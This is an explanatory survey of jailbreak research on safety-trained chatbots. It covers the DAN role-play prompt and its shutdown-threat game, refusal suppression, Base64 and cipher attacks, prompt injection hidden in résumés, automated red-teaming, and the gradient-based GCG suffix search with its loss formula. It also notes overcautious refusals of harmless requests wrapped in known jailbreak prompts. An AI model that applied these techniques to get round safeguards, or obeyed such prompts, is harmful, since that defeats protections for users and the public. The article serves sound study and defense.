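# Jailbreaks of aligned chatbots: hand-written prompts, transferable suffixes and automated red-teaming

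## How chatbots are trained to refuse, and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a language model to do something it would otherwise refuse. The term comes from iPhone owners, who used it for removing Apple's limits on what their phones could run. Companies train the language models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building weapons or breaking into computers. Users have found many ways around this training. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed work from 2022 onward and counted 116 distinct attacks and 63 defenses. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about one of its most capable models, Anthropic wrote that making any model fully immune to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

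### Why a refusal is a matter of probability

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: often a whole common word, sometimes a fragment of one or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software then picks one, usually with some randomness that favors the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer comes out one token at a time, and its overall probability is a product of the steps:

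P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The probability of each token in an answer depends on the prompt, so rewording the prompt can change any of these probabilities. It also depends on the tokens already written, so a model that opens by refusing or by agreeing to help tends to continue that way.

Pretraining sets these probabilities first. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make each token that actually came next a little more likely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic text from other models as training data. A model has to learn some chemistry to predict a chemistry textbook well, and it learns the dangerous parts too unless someone has filtered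 them out. The pretrained model isn't yet an assistant. It may well follow a question with another question, because lists of questions are common on the web.

Further training turns a pretrained language model into a chatbot. The part called safety training teaches it to refuse harmful requests while still helping with others. In outline, developers train the model on examples of good replies, then have it write its own. Human raters, or other models applying a written policy, score these replies, and developers adjust the model's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely.

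An employee who wants a day off might ask a chatbot for a fake doctor's note. The pretraining text surely contained plenty of doctor's notes, and before safety training the model is fairly likely to produce one. After safety training, most of the probability is on an apologetic opening, and the rest of the refusal follows from that opening, perhaps with an offer to help write an honest email to the boss. If the employee then says the note is a prop for a play, the weights stay the same, but the new words in the prompt may make the doctor's letterhead the most likely opening. In that case the model complies and writes the note. If there is no play, the story was a weak jailbreak.

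The model's weights did not change between the two requests, so when it refused, it already had whatever knowledge it needed to write a convincing note and did not get from the prompt. This is the simplest reason to think that safety training makes refusal likely without removing what the model knows, and it applies whenever a jailbreak brings out correct information that the user didn't supply. Further training can damage knowledge, and is sometimes designed to, but ordinary safety training rewards the model for declining, which it can do without losing knowledge.

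The text around a request affects whether a chatbot refuses it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in seven languages, with its production classifiers and monitoring switched off. The model gave a harmless response 94.67% of the time when nothing preceded the request. This rose to 99.53% when the request followed the system prompt of the consumer website claude.ai (the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of every conversation). Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from zero to 0.34%. The weights were identical in both runs. Other text can make harmful responses more likely, and Anthropic's reviewers saw some of this. Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing than its predecessor to voice an extremist persona when a request was framed as an academic or historical exercise.

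Refusals can also be partial. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes models that discuss violence for factual or historical purposes but leave out operational detail. Such replies are hard to score. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model declined to name an injection dose for a drug but then gave specific advice on making an injection safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and counts such procedural detail against the model, though a nurse at a needle exchange might well disagree with that judgment.

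### The layers of a deployed system

By 2026 the trained refusal is only one of several safeguards around a leading chatbot. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about GPT-6 Astra, lists three layers: trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats. Anthropic lists similar safeguards for Fable 5 and adds access controls, which are why it offers one set of weights under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has extra blocks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can get Mythos 5.1, which relaxes some of those blocks.

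A safeguard classifier flags harmful inputs or outputs during a conversation. It is either a separate model or a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. When it flags something, the system blocks the reply or, on most of the interfaces where Fable 5.1 runs, passes the request to an older model that is weaker at cyberattacks. Classifiers cover only chosen subjects, so one that looks for malware would not flag a forged doctor's note.

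Developers also monitor activity beyond single exchanges, because screening requests one at a time misses attacks in which every step looks harmless. At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts and conversations, trained staff read the flagged material in context, and the company can close the account along with others belonging to the same person. OpenAI also has Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. This monitoring requires records that some business customers do not want a supplier to keep. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the company made 30 days of data retention a condition of using that model so that it could study jailbreaks and respond to them, and that it lost some customer goodwill as a result. In November 2026 Anthropic began testing a compromise, described in Help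 Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), in which the logs stay in the customer's own cloud storage and automated checks search them for patterns across many requests.

For a harmful answer to reach the user, a jailbreak must get past the model's trained refusal and, where classifiers cover the subject, past the ones that check the prompt and the answer. Much of account monitoring happens afterwards, so a harmful answer can reach the user before anyone reviews it. But finding a jailbreak usually takes many failed attempts, and a monitored account keeps a record of them.

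An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published. When someone runs such a model on their own machine, its trained refusal is the only safeguard. This is consistent with Davies (2025), who estimated in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK government's AI Security Institute, that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The literature is inconsistent about which layers of defence the term covers. Anthropic defines jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, which include classifiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines them as adversarial prompts designed to get round refusal training, and it reports jailbreak tests run with the production safeguards off. Refusal rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which safeguards were on. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests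 in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the effect of training, not how many of the remaining attacks the classifiers would have caught. The older model's score may also look worse than it deserves. In the system card's fixed jailbreak tests, at least, the prompts were written by language models instructed to break earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do badly.

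### Breadth, access and success

Jailbreaks differ most in how much they unlock. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak works on a wide range of harmful requests. The story about the play is narrow if it only produces doctor's notes, but it would be universal if it also got the model to write malware and explain how to make poisons. The difference matters because serious harm tends to take many exchanges with the model. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe that consistently produces accurate, harmful information, and contrasts this with a model saying something toxic once.

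The security research nonprofit FAR.AI calls an attack universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cybersecurity (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Anthropic gives no threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scale instead. In the draft, as described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, a jailbreak scores zero for scope if it works for a single action or target and cannot be adapted, and three if it works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. These definitions don't match. Under FAR.AI's, a method that succeeds on nearly all the cybersecurity requests is universal even if it fails on every question about chemistry.

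As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably benign. It uses the term "minor jailbreak" for an attack that only gets through requests in this margin. By the literal definition, a jailbreak can therefore succeed without producing anything harmful.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as is the case for nearly everyone who uses a closed commercial model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which measure how a small change at one point in a calculation would alter the result. The attacker can use gradients to estimate which changes to the prompt would make a chosen output more likely, and so can search for effective prompts by computer instead of inventing them by hand. Anyone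 can have white-box access to an open-weight model.

An attack transfers when it works on a model other than the one it was developed on. An attacker might use both kinds of access, working out a prompt with full access to an open model and then sending it to a closed one. Transfer is easy to confuse with shopping around, which FAR.AI also warns about. Someone who shops around has a request refused by one company's model and takes it to a less protected one, whereas transfer is about whether an attack still works on a different model.

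Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a judge decides the attack worked. The judge may be a person but is now mostly another model. If an attack is tried with 100 requests and the judge finds harmful help in 30 of the answers, the rate is 30%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the model responds to the same requests when there is no attack. If it already complies with 20 of the 100 plain requests, the attack has added only ten. Mia and colleagues make the same point about defenses, since a low success rate may be due almost entirely to the model's own training rather than the defense being tested. The number of attempts matters too. In its tests with attackers that adjust their approach over several turns, OpenAI counts a success for the model only if it avoids unsafe help in every one of n attempts, so the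 score can only fall or stay the same as n grows. A judge may also count an answer as a successful attack even though the information in it is useless.

### Prompt injection

In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in prompt injection a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email. For example, a job applicant might add a line in white type to a résumé, telling any AI system that screens it to recommend the candidate. This would deceive the recruiter, who is the user.

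The trick works because the developer's instructions, the recruiter's question and the résumé all reach the model in one sequence of tokens, and nothing about a token guarantees that the model will treat it as information rather than an instruction. Developers train models to keep the two apart, with growing success: in OpenAI's automated tests of such attacks, Astra resisted 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23%. OpenAI calls these attacks indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is again the user, who tries to override the developer's instructions. The user's aim may be harmless, such as getting a shop's customer-service bot to write a poem.

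A prompt injection can also be a jailbreak, but Mia and colleagues count it as one only if it gets past an explicit safety policy and causes something prohibited. The white type on the résumé doesn't qualify, since no safety policy forbids recommending a weak candidate. A hidden line on a web page that got a browsing assistant to write malware would count as a jailbreak.

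## 2022 to mid-2023: hand-written jailbreaks and the first automated red-teaming

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. Two large studies of red-teaming language models came out in 2022, both before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. DeepMind used a language model to write the attacks, while Anthropic used paid workers.

### One language model attacks another

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) tested a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher was only pretrained, and a hand-written prompt at the start of each conversation made it behave like a chatbot. It had not been trained to refuse requests, so its failures were not jailbreaks in the strict sense, but later work on automated jailbreaks kept the three parts of the paper's design. An attacker model, also Gopher,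 writes a question x, the target model gives a reply y, and a judge model estimates the probability r(x, y) that the reply is offensive. The judge was a smaller version of Gopher that the team had trained on conversations in which people provoked chatbots.

The team compared four ways of generating questions with the attacker. In zero-shot generation, the attacker was given no examples. It continued the opening of a numbered list of questions until the team had half a million different ones. Very few of these questions were offensive, but the chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of the half million (3.7%).

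Few-shot generation puts some of those questions back into the attacker's prompt as examples to imitate. The software drew the examples at random, with a bias towards questions that had worked:

P(question is drawn) ∝ e^(r/T)

T controls the strength of the bias. With T at 0.5, for example, a question whose reply scored 0.9 would be about five times as likely to be drawn as one whose reply scored 0.1. The bias raised the share of offensive replies and kept the questions about as varied as before.

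For the supervised learning method, the team fine-tuned the attacker on the zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies, instead of changing its prompt. The success rate was similar to that of the few-shot method, but the questions were less varied.

Reinforcement learning goes further. The attacker writes a question, receives a reward that rises with r, and has its weights adjusted so that well-rewarded questions become more likely. Left to itself, such training tends to settle on a single question that scores well. The team therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the attacker's starting point, so that training minimized

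α × (distance from the starting model) + (1 − α) × (loss from the reward)

With the weakest penalty tested, the chatbot gave an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The attacker repeatedly generated questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, which tended to bring out fantasies of spying and getting away with things. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) identifies this repetition, called mode collapse, as a weakness of the whole approach.

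The 40% therefore mostly measures one weakness, and fixing it would presumably lower the figure considerably. The zero-shot questions succeeded less than a tenth as often but were far more varied. Both sets are useful to a developer, because varied questions show what kinds of failure exist, while a high success rate is closer to what a determined attacker would achieve. With a stronger penalty, the reinforcement-learning questions were about as effective and as varied as a set that paid human attackers had written for an earlier project.

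The human and automated questions also exposed different failures. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot ones. Of the 100 phrases most closely tied to offensive replies, 37 appeared nowhere in the human data. But the judge limits what such a search can find. A judge trained on offensive language won't flag a polite reply that gives out a stranger's phone number, and the team needed a separate text search to discover that the chatbot sometimes did this.

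### Crowdworkers against twelve models

For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States and asked them to make an AI assistant behave badly. The workers chose their own topics and mostly chatted for one to four turns. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, and at the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They made 38,961 attempts, and about 50 people accounted for about 80% of them.

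Anthropic used the workers' choices to train a preference model, which predicts which of two replies people would find less harmful. The assistant behind the chat window was one of twelve models, in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion weights) and four types:

- a plain language model with one sample conversation in its prompt
- the same model with 14 sample conversations that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant
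- a model using rejection sampling, which wrote 16 replies and showed only the two that the preference model scored as least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with the preference model scoring its replies

The study is best known for finding that RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend. This is encouraging for safety training, but the trend appears only when the preference model scores the replies, and Anthropic had trained the RLHF models to do well on that score. The study's other measure, the workers' own ratings, shows no clear trend with size. Rejection sampling was the hardest type to attack at any size, apparently because its replies were evasive.

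The 14 sample conversations in the prompt made no noticeable difference. That surprised the team, because the same prompt had reduced toxic replies in their earlier tests. Those tests used a fixed list of inputs, which can't adjust to the model as a person can.

People also agreed poorly on what counted as success. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 transcripts on the workers' scale. Their agreement with each other and with the original attackers was 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the ratings were reduced to yes or no. The team doubted that anyone involved could judge some of the transcripts, because a crowdworker who gets what look like bomb-making instructions usually can't tell whether they would work.

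Anthropic's own researchers had also informally tried to break the models, and they found a kind of attack missing from the workers' data. When they asked the RLHF model to play a malevolent character, it produced the abuse that such a character would. They called these "roleplay attacks" and said they worked by exploiting the model's helpfulness.

### "Do Anything Now"

ChatGPT's users found almost immediately that role-play could bypass its safeguards. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected several methods that people had discovered by the evening of ChatGPT's release. Some had stopped working within a week, according to *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*. At first, a user could tell the chatbot to switch into an unsafe mode, but after an update it replied that it had only a default mode.

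The most famous role-play prompt came from a 22-year-old college student who gave his name only as Walker. In December 2022 he posted a prompt on Reddit that asked ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", an AI free of the usual rules. As DAN, the chatbot blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's assassination and predicted to the minute when machines would escape human control. According to the Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the prompt began to fail within days, and Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was patching it. Other users reworded it until it worked again and numbered the new versions. DAN 5.0, in February 2023, added a game in which the chatbot lost points for stepping out of character and would cease to exist at zero.

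Users reported that this threat worked, although they had no way to carry it out. It can work even if the model feels no fear, because giving in is a likely continuation of a story in which someone is threatened with death.

By the spring of 2023, a small community had taken up jailbreaking as a hobby. *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) profiled Alex Albert, a student whose website let visitors post jailbreaks and vote on how well they worked. Much of what people did with them was harmless. Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, used one to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it had declined to do. OpenAI welcomed people who tested the limits of its models but warned that it might ban those who kept breaking its rules.

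Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023 across 14 sources, including Reddit, the chat service Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Of the 803 accounts that shared them, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days. On Discord, some users asked others not to repost a prompt in public, to avoid detection, and one family of prompts took 142 days to reach Reddit.

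When the team grouped the prompts by similarity of wording, DAN and its close variants formed the earliest and most widespread family. Prompts in later families were often longer and combined several tricks, such as claiming that the developer had switched on a special mode. Length alone had no clear effect on success. Most of the jailbreaks were similar in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and interactive stories, so a filter that blocks one kind will tend to block the other.

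The team then took five prompts from each of the 11 largest families and tried them on six models, using 390 questions forbidden by OpenAI's rules. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, answered 41% of the questions without a jailbreak prompt and an average of 68.5% with one. The first figure is high because the rules covered much that the model had never learned to refuse. For questions about illegal activity, the share answered rose from 5% to an average of 52%, and the most effective prompt raised it to 100%.

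Shen and colleagues named political lobbying as the most vulnerable subject, with an average success rate of 85.5% across the six models. This is misleading, because the models answered about 93% of those questions without a jailbreak, and the jailbreak prompts lowered that rate. A model playing one persona refused to write campaign emails because they were unrelated to the persona's purpose of satisfying men's desires.

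### Two ways for safety training to fail

The forum users knew which prompts worked but had no general explanation of why. In July 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed one in *Jailbroken*, and later writers still start from it. The paper describes two ways safety training fails.

They call the first "competing objectives". A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, for following instructions and for being safe. These goals usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two against the third. In one simple attack, the attacker tells the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The model writes the phrase because it has learned to follow harmless instructions and this one looks harmless. In ordinary text a refusal rarely follows such an opening, so the model goes on to answer the harmful request. When the researchers replaced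 the phrase with a neutral greeting to check that it mattered, GPT-4's rate of harmful answers fell from 22% to 6%.

Refusal suppression works in a similar way. The prompt sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal, so the model is more likely to begin by complying. In tests with the rules reversed, the attack never worked. Role-play belongs here too, because a persona prompt such as DAN is a dense set of instructions for playing a character, and refusing would break them.

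The second failure is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can understand harmful requests in some forms that it has never learned to refuse. Ciphers and other encodings are the clearest case. GPT-4 could follow instructions written in Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits, but its safety training had probably contained no harmful requests in that form. A model may also understand rare languages such as Zulu or Swahili fairly well after seeing few or no examples of refusal in them.

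The researchers tested 30 methods on 32 harmful requests and judged the answers by hand. They took or adapted the requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming. The table gives the share of requests that GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered under some of these methods. The researchers did not test translation into a rare language as a separate attack.

| Method | Failure it exploits | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
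|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 3% | 0% |
| Most effective role-play prompt | Competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| Opening phrase of agreement | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Base64 | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
| Most effective combination on GPT-4 | Both | 94% | 81% |

Each of the 32 requests succeeded on each model with at least one method. The team then tried the three best methods on 317 new requests, all of which both models refused when asked plainly. At least one of the three worked for 96% of these requests on GPT-4 and 99% on Claude. Any on-topic answer counted as a success, whether or not it was accurate.

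These results show that the two ideas are useful for generating attacks, but they are weaker evidence about what happens inside the model. The comparisons with a neutral greeting and reversed rules show that the wording matters in the way the theory predicts. However, the researchers had no access to either model's weights or training data, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. The two categories also overlap. A request in an unusual cipher usually comes with an instruction to reply in it, so it also creates a conflict between obedience and safety. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called the account a prominent hypothesis and the causes insufficiently understood. Direct evidence came only with later studies of models' internal activity.

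### Would larger models be safer?

Wei and colleagues argued that making models bigger would not solve either problem. For competing objectives, they pointed to the goal that OpenAI had set in the RLHF training of InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4. In outline, the training maximized

(preference score) − β × (distance from the base model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

where β and γ set how much the last two terms count. These terms keep the model fluent and stop it from chasing the score into nonsense. But they also mean that safety is traded off against resemblance to ordinary text throughout training, and a larger network trained towards the same goal makes the same trade.

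Training can settle such a conflict in favor of refusal. Claude v1.3 refused under every role-play prompt in the study, including those that worked on GPT-4, and there were signs that Anthropic had trained it specifically against harmful role-play. The drawback was that Claude also refused a harmless test question when it was wrapped in one of these prompts.

Their argument about mismatched generalization is stronger. A bigger model can read more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover all of them. GPT-3.5 mostly couldn't understand requests in Base64 and gave a harmful answer to only 3% of them, compared with 34% for GPT-4. But the best role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 75% of requests to GPT-4. The two models also differed in their safety training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

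This result is compatible with Ganguli and colleagues' finding that their RLHF models became harder to attack with size, although the two seem opposed. Their crowdworkers mostly held ordinary conversations, for which safety training has the most examples, and a model can improve there while becoming vulnerable to other kinds of attack. Mia and colleagues describe a similar situation in 2026. Modern models resist plain harmful requests better than their predecessors did, but strong results on those requests don't imply that a model will resist jailbreaks.

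Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 won't detect a harmful request written in it.

### What patching achieved

Developers first responded by blocking the prompts they knew about, and by the end of 2023 this worked quite well against those prompts. Shen and colleagues ran their collection on three versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Over the same period, the share of forbidden questions that the model answered without a jailbreak hardly changed. The November version also refused to add one and one when the request was inside a known jailbreak prompt. OpenAI had apparently trained the model to recognize the prompts without making it more likely to refuse the questions themselves.

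A safeguard like that is vulnerable to rewording. When the researchers paraphrased the prompts automatically or introduced typing errors, average success rose from about 10% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the technique. The best prompt's success rate rose from 48% to as much as 86%. They typically needed fewer than ten attempts to find a rewording that beat the original. Three prompts from smaller families had never stopped working and still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Separate moderation tools helped little. The best of the three that the team tested on the March version cut average success by nine percentage points.

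Wei and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4. A popular prompt that had the chatbot play an evil confidant never worked when they sent it as a user's message, but it worked on 53% of requests when they put it in the system prompt.

Patching hindered casual users, since an old prompt copied from a forum would usually get a refusal. It did much less against people who edited the prompt, and researchers later automated this editing with attacker models that revise their own prompts. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that a model may also fail when an attacker combines techniques it can resist individually, because its safety training didn't cover the combination.

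Ciphers are a good test of what remains, because there are far too many to patch one at a time. Wei and colleagues had guessed that future models would read codes that GPT-4 could not. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, found that some models could communicate in a cipher they had never seen, and that their refusals weakened or disappeared when they did. Older and smaller models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not seem to refuse harmful requests either, and were safe only because they could not use the cipher and produced gibberish.

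Results for more capable models varied. Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash gave harmful answers in all five trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five, but its answers had little detail and often broke off. GPT-5.5 usually kept refusing inside the cipher and gave way in one trial of five, but it failed every time when Rivasseau added an older jailbreak. Five trials per model is a very small sample, and all of these models now have successors, but the pattern is what mismatched generalization predicts. Rivasseau suggests that models learn to be helpful before they learn to refuse, and that helpfulness therefore carries over better to a hard and unfamiliar form of communication. GPT-5.5's results show that refusal can partly carry over too.

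The attack worked only with the models' reasoning switched off. When a model reasons before answering, it turns the message into plain English, where its safety training applies again. Here greater ability helps the defender, which Wei and colleagues did not foresee. Users can't turn off reasoning in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Rivasseau expects it and later Claude models to be mostly safe from this attack. But reasoning only helps the model itself refuse, and Rivasseau warns that such messages may still get past the classifiers around it.

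## July 2023: adversarial suffixes that transfer between models

People wrote the jailbreaks of early 2023 by hand, and a reader could usually see how each one was supposed to work. An adversarial suffix is a string that an attacker adds to the end of a request. Software finds the string by optimization, and much of it looks like gibberish. In July 2023 researchers showed that such suffixes could make safety-trained chatbots comply, and that a suffix computed on small open models sometimes also worked on ChatGPT.

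### Trigger strings before chatbots

The idea is older than chatbots. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that would push a language system towards a chosen mistake when added to any text. Their software started with filler words and repeatedly replaced them, using the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would help. Adding three unrelated words to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86% to 29%.

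The team called these strings universal because a single one worked on many inputs. One person could therefore compute a string that anyone could use. Some strings also transferred to other models. One that the team computed on a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, also made a version three times the size write racist text.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar gradient-based search for a harmless purpose, finding prompts that elicit what a model learned in pretraining. These prompts drew more accurate facts from the models than prompts written by people did.

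Chatbots with safety training looked much harder to attack this way. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, June 2023) tested whether two existing text optimizers could make each of three models produce a particular toxic word or short phrase. The better optimizer succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no chat or safety training, and 61% of the time on a version of Meta's LLaMA trained only to chat. It succeeded 8% of the time on Vicuna, a LLaMA model with further training that taught it to avoid toxic replies.

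This could mean that Vicuna was robust, or that the optimizers were poor. To find out, the team built test cases with known solutions. They fed GPT-2 up to a million strings per case, noted which ones led it to an unlikely next word, and then tested whether the optimizers could find any string with the same effect. The better optimizer solved 11% of the cases, or 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens as the known solution. Since the optimizers missed most of the solutions known to exist, their failure against Vicuna doesn't show that it was robust.

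The team also attacked four models that accept pictures as well as text, and computed images that made them produce toxic text in every trial. An optimizer can follow the gradient by changing pixel values in small steps, but it can't change text this way because tokens are discrete. The researchers conjectured that a better text optimizer would break text-only models too.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

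Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), including Carlini and Nasr, published that optimizer the next month in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They called it Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

The attacker first chooses a target, which is an opening for the model's reply that agrees to help and restates the request. The attacker doesn't need to specify the rest of the answer, because a model that begins by agreeing tends to go on to comply. The target restates the request because, with only a word of agreement as the target, the search might find a suffix that changes the subject and makes the model agree to something else.

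The software then needs a number for how far the current suffix is from producing that opening. GCG uses a loss:

L(suffix) = −Σ log p(target token | request, suffix, earlier target tokens)

The sum is over the tokens of the target, and the logarithm is natural. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to open its reply with the target.

Suppose the target has just two tokens. With the current suffix, the model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and the second, once the first is in place, a probability of 0.5. The loss is −(log 0.01 + log 0.5), or 5.30. The software swaps one token of the suffix, and the probabilities rise to 0.2 and 0.6, cutting the loss to 2.12. The chance of getting the whole target rises from 0.5% to 12%. Nearly all the improvement comes from the first token, where the model had been about to refuse.

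Finding the right swap is difficult because a suffix of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 allow about 300,000 single swaps, and testing each one means running the model. GCG uses gradients to make a shortlist. Each token enters the model as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its place in the vocabulary. Fractional entries don't correspond to real tokens, but they make it possible to calculate how the loss would change if the 1 shrank slightly and another entry grew. A single gradient calculation gives this for every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary.

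The gradient gives only rough estimates, because they hold for tiny changes and a real swap is a big one. The software therefore draws a random batch of swaps from the shortlists, runs the model on each to get its true loss, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats the procedure from there. In the toy case, even if the gradient had ranked another swap higher, the software would keep the one that reached 2.12 if the other only reduced the loss to 4.9.

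Zou and colleagues acknowledged that little of this was new. The earlier AutoPrompt method works in nearly the same way, except that it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps across the whole suffix. The team gave both methods the same amount of testing to make a model output exact harmful strings. GCG succeeded on 88% of the strings with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 2, a Meta chatbot with more thorough safety training, while AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% and 3%.

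### One suffix for many requests and several models

A suffix computed for one request on one model has limited use. To get a universal suffix, the software adds up the losses for many requests and searches for the string that lowers the total:

L(total) = Σ over models Σ over requests L(suffix)

The search begins with one request and adds another whenever the suffix works on all the current ones. The sum can include several models in the same way, as long as they divide text into the same tokens. The hope is that a suffix that works on several models depends less on the peculiarities of any one.

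For each of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, the team computed one suffix using 25 harmful requests and then tried it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of them with Vicuna and 84% with Llama 2. Suffixes tailored to a single request did worse on Llama 2, succeeding 56% of the time. Targeting many requests at once seems to have made the search more effective as well as the suffix more general.

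To attack the closed models, the researchers computed suffixes on Vicuna, or on Vicuna and Guanaco, another chatbot built on LLaMA. They then sent 388 new requests to each company's model. The table gives the percentage that succeeded with nothing added, with an instruction to open with a phrase of agreement, with the best single suffix, and with at least one of several suffixes.

| Model | Plain request | Asked to open with agreement | Best single suffix | Any of several suffixes |
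|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The rows aren't quite comparable. The team sampled eight answers from PaLM 2 for each prompt and counted a success if any was harmful, which inflates its figures relative to the rest. Claude's chat website also seemed to screen messages before they reached the model. The team had no access to the weights of any of these five models, yet four of them produced harmful answers to roughly half of the requests or more.

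One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5. Nearly all of the reworded requests then worked.

The newer models resisted the attacks better than their predecessors, but Zou and colleagues were wary of crediting this to improved safety training. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly a copy of GPT-3.5, and work on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its copies. Claude 2 may have been safer partly because nobody had built an open copy of it. The researchers suggested testing this by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether the attacks then transferred better.

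The researchers told the companies about the attack before publishing. They expected the strings in the paper to stop working, but blocking those strings would not stop anyone from computing new ones.

### How reliable is transfer?

Transfer makes suffixes a practical danger. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* that someone who has a model's weights can simply fine-tune its refusals away and doesn't need a suffix. A suffix is most useful against a model whose weights are secret, and the attacker has to find that suffix using another model.

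Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that suffixes transferred much less consistently than the first results had suggested. They computed suffixes again on the same kinds of open models, three times for each combination, and tried them on 13 open models. They used a judge model instead of searching for stock refusal phrases, and subtracted each model's success rate on plain requests. The suffixes did not raise the success rate on three of the models, including the smaller Llama 2. Suffixes computed on the smaller Llama 2 failed on the larger one, and vice versa.

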